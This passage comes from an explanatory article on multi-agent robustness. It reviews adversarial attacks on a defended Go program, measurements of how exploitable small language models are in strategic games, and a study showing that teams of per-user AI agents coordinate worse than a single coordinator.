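| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | A new adversary won 81% of games |
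| Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer | The retrained adversary won 78% of games |

In the first two cases, training the adversary took only 8% and less than 5% of the computation used for the defence or the defended program. The defences still made attacks harder. The new adversary that won 81% of games after nine rounds won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions per move. Another adversary, with more training, won 42% even against a much deeper search.

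The nine-round program lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, so anyone who reused those adversaries as the test would have wrongly judged it nearly safe. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. They suspect that the original weakness came from self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that reason as it does. They suggest policy-space response oracles as a possible remedy, but did not test it.

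### Language models that train against a fixed pool

Developers mostly test language models on fixed sets of questions. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, object that a benchmark "does not respond when the system improves", whereas people, institutions and other programs do. They expect a gap between test results and performance in use that grows with capability, because a stronger system gives others more reason to adapt. Their position paper does not measure this gap.

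In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) measured how exploitable two small open models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, were before and after training. They first trained the models to imitate expert strategies, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that penalizes being exploited, colluding and harming outsiders. The "exploit" score is the average extra payoff that scripted adversaries, such as one that always defects, get from the model compared with a passive opponent.

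| Game | Model | Untrained | After imitation | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Gemma | 0.703 | 0.828 | 0.703 |
| | Qwen | 5.000 | 3.125 | 1.250 |
| Auction | Gemma | 0.146 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| | Qwen | 0.042 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Negotiation | Gemma | 0.06 | 6.03 | 0.14 |
| | Qwen | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Kuhn poker | Gemma | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Qwen | 0.705 | 0.347 | 0.000 at step 75, 0.847 at the end |

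(For Gemma in the prisoner's dilemma, the paper's text gives 0.625 at every stage, which also means no improvement.)

Testing Gemma's negotiation only against cooperative partners would have missed a weakness it learned from imitation. Imitation raised its payoff against these partners from 6.04 to 7.05, but it also taught the model to concede too readily, and adversaries gained about a hundred times as much from playing against Gemma as before. The full training raised Gemma's payoff against cooperative partners to 10.93 and removed almost all of the weakness. Arumugam and colleagues write that imitation consistently made the models easier to exploit, but in their tables this happened in only four of the eight cases.

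An exploit score of zero is limited evidence that a policy is close to an equilibrium. The score is an average over a fixed pool of adversaries that was also part of training, whereas a deviation gain depends on the best possible opponent. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, an equilibrium policy loses at most 1/18 of a chip (about 0.056) per hand on average, even in the worse seat. Qwen at step 75 had an exploit score of zero but lost 0.267 chips per hand to the ordinary training opponents. Unless that loss was mostly due to chance, its policy was far from an equilibrium and playing the adversaries did not reveal this.

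### One agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied larger models that had not trained together for the task. In each of 77 scenarios, several users made competing requests for something scarce. Either one coordinating agent served all the users, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. The table gives each result as a percentage of the best achievable, except for the clinic, where it gives the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. The clinic figures are for cases in which the facts about a patient arrived over several calls.

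| Shared resource | Model | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for merging code | Claude Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 70 |
| | GPT-5.6-sol | 93 | 57 |

For the budget and the code queue, Paliskara and colleagues also ran a single agent for a single user, which is close to a test with benign rivals. Teams of eight or sixteen agents sharing the budget did worse than the lone agent. Testing one agent alone could not show that agents in larger teams tend to do nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once, compared with 10% and 25% in teams of sixteen, although the scenarios also differed between team sizes. This inaction resembles the junction where every level-1 car waits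 for the others.

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group order or booking, and one user had a special request. The agent that placed the order was sent the request in at least 94% of cases but received it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Testing with partners who always wait their turn would have hidden this failure. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failed runs, 73% succeeded if they blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% if they changed nothing.

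These comparisons measure what the group loses by dividing control, which is different from a deviation gain. For example, mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma involves such a loss but no deviation gain. The loss is not inevitable, since in the clinic, clearer instructions to every agent raised the Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95% over all scenarios, above the coordinator's 84%.

To estimate the deviation gain, one would freeze all but one of the agents and train the remaining agent for its own user. Paliskara and colleagues did not do this, and it would take a lot of compute. Running a team of Opus 5 agents once through 74 of the scenarios takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario on average, so a learner that needed 1,000 attempts at one scenario would use about 46 billion tokens.
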